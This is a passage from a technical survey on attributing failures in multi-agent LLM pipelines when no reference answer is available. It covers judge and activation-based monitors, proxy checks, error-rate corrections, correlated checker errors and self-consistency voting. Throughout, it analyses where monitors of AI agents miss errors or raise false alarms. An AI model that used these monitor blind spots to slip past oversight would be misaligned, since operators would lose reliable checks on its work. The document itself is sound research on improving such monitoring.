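Removing the answer lowered step accuracy by 4 points, while removing the inputs lowered it by 11. Without the inputs, a judge can see the order of the agents' outputs but not what each agent received. If an executor calculates a refund without the discount, the outputs alone don't show whether it ignored the discount or never received it, and a different stage is at fault in each case. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures from the outputs alone.

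This is good news for operators, because they can record inputs if they handle storage and privacy, whereas the reference answer doesn't exist. The benchmark has no condition that removes both the inputs and the answer, so the combined loss is unmeasured and may not equal the sum of the two separate losses.

Early errors are hard to find even with a complete log. In runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team of agents, the judge identified the right step for 52 percent of errors in the last third of the run but only 8 percent of those in the first third. Early errors in these runs are often bad plans or wrong assignments, whose effects aren't visible until a later agent gets stuck.

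### Nobody tells a live system that a run failed

When researchers withhold the answer, they still give the judge the outcome label. Every run in Who&When and TraceElephant is a failure, and researchers reveal this by asking the judge to name the step that caused the failure. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues explicitly assume that each trace "is known to have failed".

Some runs of a live pipeline succeed and others fail, and a judge that has to name a faulty step will name one even in a successful run. In run E of the mug example, the executor corrected the planner's figure of $30. A judge that mistook the run for a failure could easily blame the planner for an error that never reached the customer. Even when a run does fail, the agents may not be responsible. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, the annotators started with 100 failed runs of a tool-using agent and excluded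 12 because the agent's behavior hadn't caused the failure.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied what a monitor can do when it receives neither the answer nor the outcome. Their collection, SILENT-Bench, contains conversations between an agent and a simulated airline or retail customer. The final state of the database determines success, so the researchers know the outcome, but the monitor receives only the run. The failures are silent because the agent raises no error and ends with a fluent reply.

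The usual way to monitor such an agent is to ask another language model whether the run succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif gave this job to Mistral-24B, which called 99 percent of the runs failures. Because 596 of the 660 runs had failed, a judge like this is right about 90 percent of the time, but its verdicts are useless for telling failed runs from successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif therefore also ranked the runs by the probability that the model assigned to its verdict. This ranking had an AUROC of 0.433, with a 95 percent interval from 0.358 to 0.501, so it placed failures above successes no more often than chance (0.5). Successful and abandoned conversations can both end with the agent handing the customer to a person, and the text doesn't show what is in the database.

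This test used one mid-sized model with one prompt, so a stronger judge may do better. But Naagarajan and Streif cite a study of a related benchmark in which five judges with five prompting strategies never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65.

Simply counting the steps did better than the judge, with an AUROC of 0.716, because failing runs tend to be longer. The best single signal came from inside the agent's own model. At each step *t*, just before the agent acts, the monitor reads the model's internal activations *h*ₜ and measures how far they lie from those seen in successful runs:

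*z*ₜ = ‖(*h*ₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √*d*.

In this formula, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations over successful runs, and *d* is the number of dimensions. Scoring each run by its largest *z*ₜ gave an AUROC of 0.787. The AUROC fell to 0.624 for failures in which no tool had returned an error either.

Naagarajan and Streif call the method label-free because it uses no failed runs, but it does use successful runs, which the operator must identify, for example from what happened to the customer afterwards. It also requires access to activations, which companies that sell models through an API generally don't provide. A substitute that compared only the text of each run with the text of successful runs scored 0.551.

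The more serious limit appears when failures are rare. If the monitor's threshold flags 10 percent of successful runs, failures make up 25 percent of the flagged runs when 5 percent of all runs fail, but 6 percent when 1 percent fail. At the 5 percent rate, the monitor would flag about 32 of the 50 failures in 1,000 runs, along with 95 successful runs. If a judge then names the right step in 26 percent of the flagged failures, the rate the searching agent achieved on TraceElephant without the answer, the operator gets about 8 correct verdicts from 127 flagged runs. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from two benchmarks, but it shows how much easier the task becomes when researchers select failed runs in advance.

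### Rules that never read the trace

SILENT-Bench also shows that a high attribution score can be misleading. On three of its failure groups, always blaming the last step was correct 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time. None of the tested methods did as well, including a GPT-4o judge that read the runs.

The way the labels were made explains this. Naagarajan and Streif looked for the point at which failure became unavoidable, which is close to the idea of inevitable failure in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They found the correct final state of the database by carrying out the right actions on a fresh copy. For each change the agent had made, they then checked whether the right actions could still lead to that state afterwards. The decisive step is the earliest change after which they couldn't.

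Only 66 of the 596 failures had a decisive step, one that put the customer's goal out of reach. In the others, the agent stopped too soon while the goal was still within reach, for example by giving up without issuing a refund that could still be issued. The convention is to label these runs at the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end. On the failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, the accuracy of the best positional rule fell to nearly chance level.

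A judge can score badly because it uses a different definition of the decisive step from the one behind the labels. Mistral-24B agreed with 41 percent of the labels on airline runs by a small Llama model and 5 percent of those on runs by a large one. After the researchers explained that the decisive step in an abandoned task is the one where the agent gives up, agreement rose to 85 percent for the small model and 31 percent for the large one.

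The share of failures that have a decisive step varies with the agent and the task. In airline runs, it ranged from zero for one model to about 35 percent for another. Almost no failures in retail runs had one, but 87 percent did in a telecom benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the agent. A team therefore can't assume its own failures resemble those in any published collection.

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting the lift, which is a method's accuracy minus that of the best rule based on position alone:

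*L* = accuracy − accuracy of the best positional rule.

Each candidate rule always picks the same step as the one to blame: the first, the middle or the last. On Who&When, blaming the first step is correct for 15.9 percent of the algorithm-generated runs, and blaming the last is correct for about 12 percent of the hand-crafted ones.

These figures change what the 2025 comparison shows. When GPT-4o had the answer, its step-by-step judging was almost 10 points better than always naming the first step. Its accuracy fell to 15.31 percent without the answer, slightly worse than that rule, so the answer accounted for its whole advantage over a rule that doesn't depend on the run's contents. On the hand-crafted runs, GPT-4o's best result, 8.77 percent, was in any case lower than the score from always naming the last step.

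Later methods do better. Without the answer, SOAP scores 47.6 and 34.5 percent, far above the positional rules, although these figures come from only half the runs. Naagarajan and Streif find that several published systems keep a clear lead, with the best scoring 3.2 times as high as the first-step rule. But none of the methods they ran themselves on agent traces had a lead that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

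### How far to trust the labels

All these accuracies measure agreement with attribution labels, and the annotators of both Who&When and TraceElephant had to settle doubts or disagreements before agreeing on their labels. Another benchmark, TRAIL, lets annotators mark as many errors as they find. Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one error in 81 percent of its 143 traces, with an average of four per trace. When a benchmark labels only one of several real errors, a judge that identifies a different one gets no credit.

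Doubtful labels affect both conditions, with and without the answer, so they don't obviously favor either. But they add noise, which makes a difference of 2 or 4 points hard to interpret.

Researchers can avoid disputes about what caused a failure by creating it themselves. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) takes successful runs, replays each one exactly up to a chosen step, and injects an error there. According to *ReCast*, the benchmark keeps only the runs that then fail. The agent, step and kind of error are known for all 12,326 of these runs because the error was injected. Even so, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the runs have several acceptable labels, so more than one step can be a defensible choice.

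Some of the benchmark's tasks have no reference answer to withhold. The *whowhen pro* dataset card lists the answer as part of each task record, but that field is empty for simulated household tasks such as putting a cellphone on a desk, where success means that the room is in a particular state.

Injected errors have a different weakness in that they can sometimes be found from the wording of a single step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) audited three benchmarks to test whether a simple program could find the labeled step without comparing it with the rest of the run. In the 311 *Who&When Pro* runs of ALFAgent, an agent that performs household tasks in a text game, a classifier that looked only at the words of one step at a time found the injected error every time. For a second system, smolagents, it found 95 percent of the errors. Such a classifier can't detect contradictions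 between steps, such as an agent claiming to hold a book it never found.

ALFAgent's runs also contained an even simpler clue to the faulty step. The benchmark injected each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and when the run resumed after that step, the log contained no more reasoning. Naming the last step with reasoning was therefore correct in 310 of the 311 runs.

Current general-purpose models didn't seem to use this clue. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 identified the right step in 56 to 59 percent of the runs. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, so that the clue pointed to the wrong place, accuracy fell by 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 9 points for Claude Sonnet 5. Models trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100 percent on the original runs, but the added reasoning lowered their scores by 31 to 99 points. A team that trained its own judge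 this way would see an excellent test score and then get poor verdicts on real failures.

These clues may also explain some of the high scores that others report. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs of *Who&When Pro* because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". In the benchmark's video runs, the position of the error is a strong clue. Averaged over two systems, always naming the last step was right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 59.8 percent for GPT-4.1.

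In Aegis, where the task is to name every faulty agent in a conversation, 417 of the names in the labels match no agent in the conversation, mostly because of differences in capitalization or spacing. GPT-4.1's lead over simply blaming every agent also depends on the measure used. With partial credit, GPT-4.1 scores 50.0 and blaming every agent scores 49.2. When only exactly correct sets count, the scores are 20.7 and 1.5 percent.

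The third benchmark in the audit, AFTraj, contains both injected errors and errors that agents made on their own. It also comes closer to live monitoring than Who&When does, because the judge reads a growing part of the run and must decide after each turn whether anything has gone wrong yet. Xu and Gao tested it on 163 failures:

| Method | All 163 | 55 natural errors | 108 injected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
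| Classifier on a model's internal activations | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| Classifier that reads the words of one turn | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |

On natural errors, the word classifier and the activation classifier both score far below the language models, although overall the word classifier matches GPT-4.1 and the activation classifier scores highest. Part of the gap on natural errors may come from the subject matter, because all the coding failures in the collection are injected and most of the natural failures come from other kinds of task. A deployed pipeline produces only natural errors, so an operator choosing a method should give those results more weight, even though they come from just 55 runs.

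## How errors in a substitute check distort blame

An operator without a reference answer can still run Barrak's blame function by substituting a proxy answer for *y*. The simplest proxy is the answer that most of the stages gave. In run D of the mug example, the planner answers $30, the executor corrects this to $24, and the critic changes it back to $30. With the true answer of $24, the function assigns the blame to the critic. But the majority answer is $30, which matches the published answer, so with the proxy the run counts as a success. The function then assigns blame only to the executor, the one stage that got the refund right, recording a harm for its change from $30 and a repair for the critic's change back.

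The vote fails whenever two or more stages give the same wrong answer:

| Planner, executor, critic | Verdict with the true answer, $24 | Verdict with the majority answer, $30 |
|---|---|---|
| $30, $30, $30 | Planner error; the planner is the origin | Success, no flags |
| $24, $30, $30 | Executor harm; the executor is the origin | Success; planner error, executor repair |
| $30, $24, $30 | Planner error, executor repair, critic harm; the critic is the origin | Success; executor harm, critic repair |
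| $30, $30, $24 | Success; planner error, critic repair | Critic harm; the critic is the origin |

In the last row, the critic corrected a wrong answer and is blamed for introducing an error. A proxy based on the majority answer of these three stages can blame only the critic. The function looks for an origin only when the critic's published answer differs from the proxy, which can happen only if the planner and executor both gave the majority answer. In at least 198 of the 228 failed runs on AGIEval, the error began with the planner, and this proxy would not have blamed the planner in any of them.

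A wrong proxy answer from any other source does the same kind of damage. It makes the check mark right answers as errors and accept wrong answers that happen to match the proxy.

### The test oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty long before language models existed. They call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect program behavior a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the test oracle problem. The problem is worst for programs that people write to find an answer they don't know, which include most deployed agent pipelines. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs non-testable.

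In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, so its sensitivity is 100 percent. It is complete if it accepts everything that is right, so its false alarm rate is zero. In general, no real oracle is both sound and complete.

Testers also have a form of majority vote called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the system uses the answer most versions agree on. This works to the extent that the versions fail on different inputs. Pipeline stages are a poor substitute for independent versions because the executor reads the planner's answer before giving its own.

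Blame assignment compares verdicts on successive outputs, so one mistaken verdict can do more damage than in ordinary testing, which usually needs only one verdict per output. If a check wrongly rejects the executor's answer but accepts the answers before and after it, the record will show that the executor harmed the answer and the critic repaired it, though neither happened.

### A check that only passes or flags

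Many verifier agents and unit tests supply no answer to compare with the stages' answers. They only pass an output or flag it. Suppose such a check has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, and the stage it checks is wrong 10 percent of the time. In 1,000 outputs, the operator can expect these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
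| Right outputs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The check flags 17 percent of the outputs, and 53 percent of its flags are false. With *e* for the stage's true error rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false alarm rate, the chance that a flagged output is really wrong is

*s* · *e* / (*s* · *e* + *f* · (1 − *e*)),

a standard formula from medical testing that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out. As with the monitor for silent failures, false flags make up a larger share when errors are rarer: 70 percent if the stage is wrong only 5 percent of the time.

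Suppose the operator applies this check separately to all three stages. In runs where all three answers are right, the check passes the planner and flags the executor 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 percent of the time, and the blame function records each case as an executor harm. False critic harms are equally common. Barrak's true harm rates ranged from 0.25 to 1.90 percent, so the false harms would far outnumber the real ones.

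The false failures are also spread unevenly across the stages. In 1,000 of these faultless runs, the check flags the published answer 100 times. The function assigns 90 of these failures to the critic, 9 to the executor and 1 to the planner. The operator can avoid the false harms by checking each distinct answer once and reusing the verdict whenever it recurs. If the three answers are identical, they then pass or fail together, but the 100 false failures remain and the function assigns them all to the planner. A team comparing stages could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same runs, depending on whether it reused verdicts.

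### Correcting the average

An operator who knows the check's two error rates can work back from the flag rate to the true error rate. The flag rate *q* combines flags on wrong outputs with flags on right ones:

*q* = *s* · *e* + *f* · (1 − *e*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*) · *e*.

Solving for *e* gives

*e* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

or, in words, true rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate). In the example, (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is the true error rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that judge other models' outputs.

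The correction works for averages but not for the verdict on a single output. The flag rate of one output is 1 if the check flags it and 0 if it doesn't, so the formula returns either 0.9 / 0.7, about 1.29, or −0.1 / 0.7, about −0.14. Neither number makes sense as a verdict, although 170 outputs at the first value and 830 at the second add up to exactly 100, the number of wrong outputs. The formula corrects the total for false flags and missed errors, but it doesn't identify which 90 of the 170 flags are false. The operator knows only that any one flagged output has a 47 percent chance of being wrong. That may be enough to decide which model should plan, but not whether to rerun a particular customer's refund.

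Comparing stages also requires measuring the check's error rates separately for each stage. Suppose the planner and the executor are each wrong 10 percent of the time, and the check catches 80 percent of the errors of both. Its false alarm rate is 20 percent on plans, which are harder to judge, and 5 percent on the executor's answers. It then flags 26 percent of the plans and 12.5 percent of the answers. An operator who corrects these figures by assuming a 10 percent false alarm rate for both stages would estimate that the planner is wrong 23 percent of the time and the executor 4 percent, when the true rate for both is 10 percent.

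Even the right correction formula gives a very uncertain result when the sample of labeled outputs is small. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) analyze a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowers the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with almost no infections or with a rate several times the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from the false alarm rate, which was estimated from 32 people known to be uninfected, one of whom tested positive.

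Studies of language models have the same problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the catalogs had only three labels for estimating one of the judge's error rates, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected a difference between two test conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, but the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7. An operator comparing two candidate models for the same stage needs this kind of difference. The uncertainty also grows as *s* and *f* approach each other, because the formula divides by the gap between them. If they are equal, the flag rate carries no information about the error rate.

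*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a production agent that takes food and drink orders and an automatic gate that decides whether each test conversation passes. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover an error rate from a flag rate of zero.

The cause was mostly how the parts of the check were connected. A language model judged every conversation and, in a set of 220, noted a suspected bug in 125. But the gate did not use these notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge also had only three categories for its scores, and it filed 113 of 114 notes about the shopping cart or order confirmation under "brand voice".

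The defects that got through followed a pattern. Most involved a relation between turns, such as an item that appeared in the cart without the customer having ordered it. In a pipeline checked by such a gate, a stage that tracks the cart would look faultless, and a stage that only writes replies would look worse by comparison.

### Long traces

Step-by-step judging blames the first step flagged, which gives the check an opportunity for a false alarm at every step before the real error. If the first error is at step *k*, the method names it only when the check passes all *k* − 1 earlier steps and then flags step *k*. Assuming that the check errs independently at each step, the probability is

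(1 − *f*)^(*k* − 1) · *s*.

For an error at step 15, the chance that the check identifies the right step is 0.9¹⁴ × 0.8, or about 18 percent. In 77 percent of such runs, the check has already flagged a correct step. Raising the sensitivity to 100 percent would increase the chance of identifying the right step only to 23 percent. The false alarm rate *f* matters far more. To identify the right step 70 percent of the time with a sensitivity of 80 percent, (1 − *f*)¹⁴ must be at least 0.875, which requires a false alarm rate below 1 percent.

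| Position of the error | False alarm rate 10% | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 52.5% | 76.8% | 79.7% |
| Step 15 | 18.3% | 69.5% | 78.9% |
| Step 50 | 0.5% | 48.9% | 76.2% |

Traces of 50 steps are not unusual. According to Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, the hand-crafted runs in Who&When average 52 turns and reach 130, though the algorithm-generated ones have at most ten.

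False alarms also occur in successful runs. With a false alarm rate of 10 percent per step, the check flags at least one step in 79 percent of faultless 15-step runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem with a verifier that scores an agent after every action. On a question-answering benchmark, a threshold meant to allow false alarms in at most 40 percent of successful runs produced them in 60 percent.

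*E-valuator* addresses this by setting the threshold for whole runs. It takes runs known to have succeeded, records the worst score in each, and chooses a threshold that few of these scores cross. Used alone, this threshold cut the false alarm rate to 12 percent but caught only 36 percent of failing runs. *E-valuator* therefore also estimates how much more likely the whole sequence of scores is in a failing run than in a successful one. This caught 78 percent of failing runs, with a false alarm rate of 31 percent. The method flags runs that are probably failing but does not identify which step caused the failure.

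Checking steps in order can also blame the wrong step even when the check makes no mistakes, because it flags the first error in a run, which is often one that the agent later repaired. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. The annotators found 381 errors, or 7.62 per run, but only one in each run was labeled critical. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, and another 22 stayed uncorrected but had no effect.

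*TRAJDEBUG* therefore follows each error through the rest of the run. It discards errors that the agent resolved with little effort or that did not affect the outcome, and a language model chooses the critical error from those that remain. It found the labeled step in 34.1 percent of runs on average across seven datasets, against 25.7 percent when the same model only read the trace. The other methods in the comparison fell from 35–50 percent on short traces to below 15 percent on long ones, while *TRAJDEBUG* stayed above 20 percent.

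Some judges handle long runs better than the formula predicts. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked models to label each step of an agent's run as correct, neutral or incorrect. The best model labeled 81.6 percent of steps correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would label every step of a ten-step run correctly only 13 percent of the time. Yet it found the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8 percent of runs. Confusing a neutral step with a correct one doesn't lower this score, and many first errors came early. The judges also tended to approve steps, which means fewer false alarms but more missed errors.

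Methods that read the whole trace before choosing a step tend to choose one that is too late. In *TrajAudit* (2026), 81 percent of the misplaced verdicts fell after the true step, with an average delay of 14.5 steps, often because a flawed plan became visible only when the agent acted on it. Blaming the first flag, by contrast, tends to pick a step that is too early if false alarms are common. The better choice depends partly on where a system's errors usually occur, which varies. Naagarajan and Streif found the labeled step at the end of most runs in their own collection, but in the middle or near the beginning in others.

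### When the check makes the same mistakes as the stage

The calculation for step 15 assumed that false alarms at different steps are independent. But a real check can raise false alarms throughout a run, for example because the run uses an unfamiliar format. If all the false alarms fell in the same tenth of runs, the other nine tenths would have none, and the method would name step 15 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent instead of 18 percent.

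Dependence between the check and the stage is more dangerous because it hides errors. A model that misreads the refund policy as a planner will probably misread it as a verifier too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple version of this problem, in which two models judge the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

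*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and a better model accepts 5 percent, both accept the same false claim 0.5 percent of the time when their errors are independent. If the weaker model shares all of the better model's errors, that rises to 5 percent. The individual accuracies are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to determine how well one model checks the other. Across 15 open-weight models, up to 37 percent of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false.

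Shared mistakes also make the Rogan–Gladen correction inaccurate if the operator measured the check's sensitivity on errors unlike those the agent makes. Suppose a check catches 80 percent of the errors a developer planted but only 30 percent of the planner's own errors, and wrongly flags 10 percent of correct plans. If 10 percent of the plans contain errors, the check flags 12 percent of all plans, 3 percent correctly and 9 percent falsely. With the measured sensitivity of 80 percent, the formula then estimates the planner's error rate at 2.9 percent. For an executor with the same true error rate, whose errors the check does catch 80 percent of the time, the estimate is 10 percent. The planner therefore appears to make less than a third as many errors as the executor, because the check tends to make the same mistakes as the planner.

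*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between models from the same developer, which is a reason to use a checker from another developer. It also found stronger correlation between models that are individually more accurate. Mixing model families brought little benefit in Gorbett and colleagues' tests of classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The checker's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

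Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They show each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. Exactly one is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The rate at which this happens is a lower limit on how often they accept the same false claim. In the paper's illustration, two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs of claims, and the test detects the 6 in which both also accept the true claim. In the other 4, both models reject the true claim, which looks the same as two correct judgments. The more consistent a checker is, the fewer of its shared errors this test can detect.

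## Self-consistency as a substitute label

A stage that makes a random mistake will often get the answer right on another attempt. An operator can therefore send the stage the same input several times, with enough sampling randomness for the answers to vary, and group the answers that mean the same thing. The largest group's answer becomes the proxy answer, and its share of the samples is the confidence. If the shop's executor answers $24 in seven of ten samples, $30 in two and $40 in one, the proxy answer is $24 with a confidence of 70 percent, and a recorded answer of $30 counts as an error.

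Wang and colleagues introduced this vote in 2022, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, to make answers more accurate. It added 5 to 17 percentage points on single questions, as Mehta (2026) notes in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*. Farquhar and colleagues turned repeated sampling into an error detector in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then measures how widely the answers scatter. With *p*ᵍ as the share of answers in group *g*, a simple version of the entropy is

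*H* = −Σ *p*ᵍ ln *p*ᵍ,

which is zero if all the answers agree. The split of seven, two and one gives 0.80. A split of seven, one, one and one gives 0.94, although the largest group is the same size.

### What to repeat

An operator can rerun a single stage, rerun the whole pipeline, or ask different models the same question. Agreement between the outputs means something different in each case.

| What the operator repeats | What the agreement replaces | Extra calls with three stages | Errors that stay hidden |
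|---|---|---|---|
| Each stage, ten times on its recorded input | The judgment of each stage's output | 30 | Errors in the recorded input, and errors the stage always makes |
| The whole pipeline, ten times | The outcome label | 30 | Errors the pipeline always makes |
| The customer's question, once to each of ten models | The reference answer | 10 | Errors the models share |

An operator can assign blame by repeating each stage on its recorded input and comparing the agreement among samples at successive stages. The operator blames the stage where agreement falls most, measuring the planner's fall from 100 percent. Suppose the planner in run B answers $24 in nine of ten samples, the executor answers $30 in six and $24 in four, and the critic approves $30 in nine. Agreement falls by 10 points at the planner and 30 at the executor, so the operator correctly blames the executor.

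The critic's 90 percent agreement is not evidence that $30 is correct, because all its samples were based on the same wrong answer from the executor. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about reading a model's answer repeatedly during a single chain of reasoning. Those answers share most of their earlier reasoning, so an error there makes them all wrong.

Agreement can also fall because a stage repairs an error. Suppose the planner in run E answers $30 in nine of ten samples. The executor receives $30 but can work out the discount, and it answers $24 in six samples and $30 in four. Agreement falls from 90 to 60 percent, so the rule assigns blame to the executor, which corrected the mistake. The fall shows that the executor tends to reach a different answer from the one it received, but the operator still has to find out which is right. Small falls may also be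 sampling noise. With ten samples per stage, a fall from 90 to 70 percent is barely larger than its standard error of 17 points.

Rerunning the whole pipeline lets the planner's mistakes vary too. If seven of ten reruns end in $24, the operator can put $24 in place of *y* in Barrak's function and grade the recorded answers of all three stages. The stages' answers must still be comparable, and the reruns need a test copy of the order system, because otherwise each one may issue the customer another refund.

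### What five votes are worth

Suppose a model answers every question correctly 60 percent of the time, its samples are independent, and each question has only one tempting wrong answer. A majority of five samples is right if at least three are right, which has the probability

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68.3 percent.

A larger majority is also more likely to be right. A unanimous answer is right 88 percent of the time, a four-to-one majority 77 percent, and a three-to-two majority 60 percent.

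A second model is also right 60 percent of the time, but it is always right on 60 percent of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Its five samples agree on every question, so taking the majority answer leaves accuracy at 60 percent, and the operator cannot use agreement to tell right answers from wrong ones. An operator who ranked planners by agreement would prefer this model to the first, although both make the same number of errors.

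Real models fall between these extremes. If a model is right 80 percent of the time on half the questions and 40 percent on the other half, a single sample is right 60 percent of the time and a vote of five samples is right 63.0 percent of the time. Accuracy falls to 62.8 percent with seven votes and approaches 50 percent as more are added, because voting makes the wrong answer nearly certain on the harder half. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy rose and then fell in this way as the number of calls grew.

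Voting works much better when wrong answers differ from each other. In the first example, if no two wrong answers ever matched, two right samples would outvote three wrong ones, and a vote of five would be right 91 percent of the time instead of 68 percent.

### How often models repeat their mistakes

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often errors coincide. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a problem, and *n*ₐ of them are the particular answer *a*, the probability that two wrong answers match is

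*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Althoubi compared two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised *C* in all ten comparisons, for example from 38 to 51 percent for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, so there were fewer problems on which a vote could go wrong. On the mathematics problems, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement with or without reasoning. An operator who switches to a reasoning model will see fewer errors, but resampling is less likely to expose the ones that remain.

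Semantic entropy also fails to detect mistakes that a model repeats across samples. Althoubi cites Tan and colleagues (2025), who drew fifteen samples per question. Entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.88 when the samples varied, but 0.46, slightly below chance, when the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

Such errors can be common on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. In 77 percent of cases on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and 48 percent of those majority answers were wrong. Some of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would exaggerate the error rate.

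More accurate models also repeat their mistakes. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. The testers reworded each question several ways, and 60 percent of the errors had at least 80 percent agreement across the versions. In the paper's own experiments, which used two small models on GPQA Diamond, Althoubi reports that voting lowered accuracy on 57 percent of the problems for one model and 66 percent for the other.

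Multiple-choice questions add a source of false agreement. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order in only 35 percent of cases, because the model was partly choosing by position in the list. The stages in Barrak's pipeline answer with letters, so anyone resampling such a pipeline should shuffle the options each time and compare the content of the answers.

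Asking different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice would give 33 percent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, fewer than the best single model, which was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent.

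Ding also found that models from different developers share some mistakes. Among the questions given to both models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14, and they gave the same wrong answer to 10 of those, about twice as many as expected by chance.

These shared errors bias comparisons between stages. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too high, especially if they came from the same developer, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as right. More accurate models scored too low because they got no credit for correct answers where the key was wrong. Grading a pipeline this way would make a weak planner look better than it is and a strong executor look worse than it is.

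### Agents that take many steps

In a multi-step task, one early decision can determine everything that follows, so a vote can correct less. Mehta ran agents based on four models ten times each on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. A vote of three runs improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. Agreement was more useful as a filter. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B answered only if all three runs agreed, they answered 54 to 62 percent of the questions, and 87 to 88 percent of those answers were right, 6 to 14 points above single-run accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one point from the same filter.

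An operator could use these unanimous answers as proxy labels and leave the other runs unlabeled. GPT-5's runs agreed on 55 percent of the questions, and 12 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. The operator would therefore record about a third of the model's errors as correct answers. The other two thirds would be missing from the blame statistics because they occurred on questions where the runs disagreed.

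To assign blame, an operator needs to measure agreement at a single step, but such agreement predicted failure poorly. Mehta found that agreement on second-step actions predicted whether the majority answer was right with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 for the best measures taken over complete runs.

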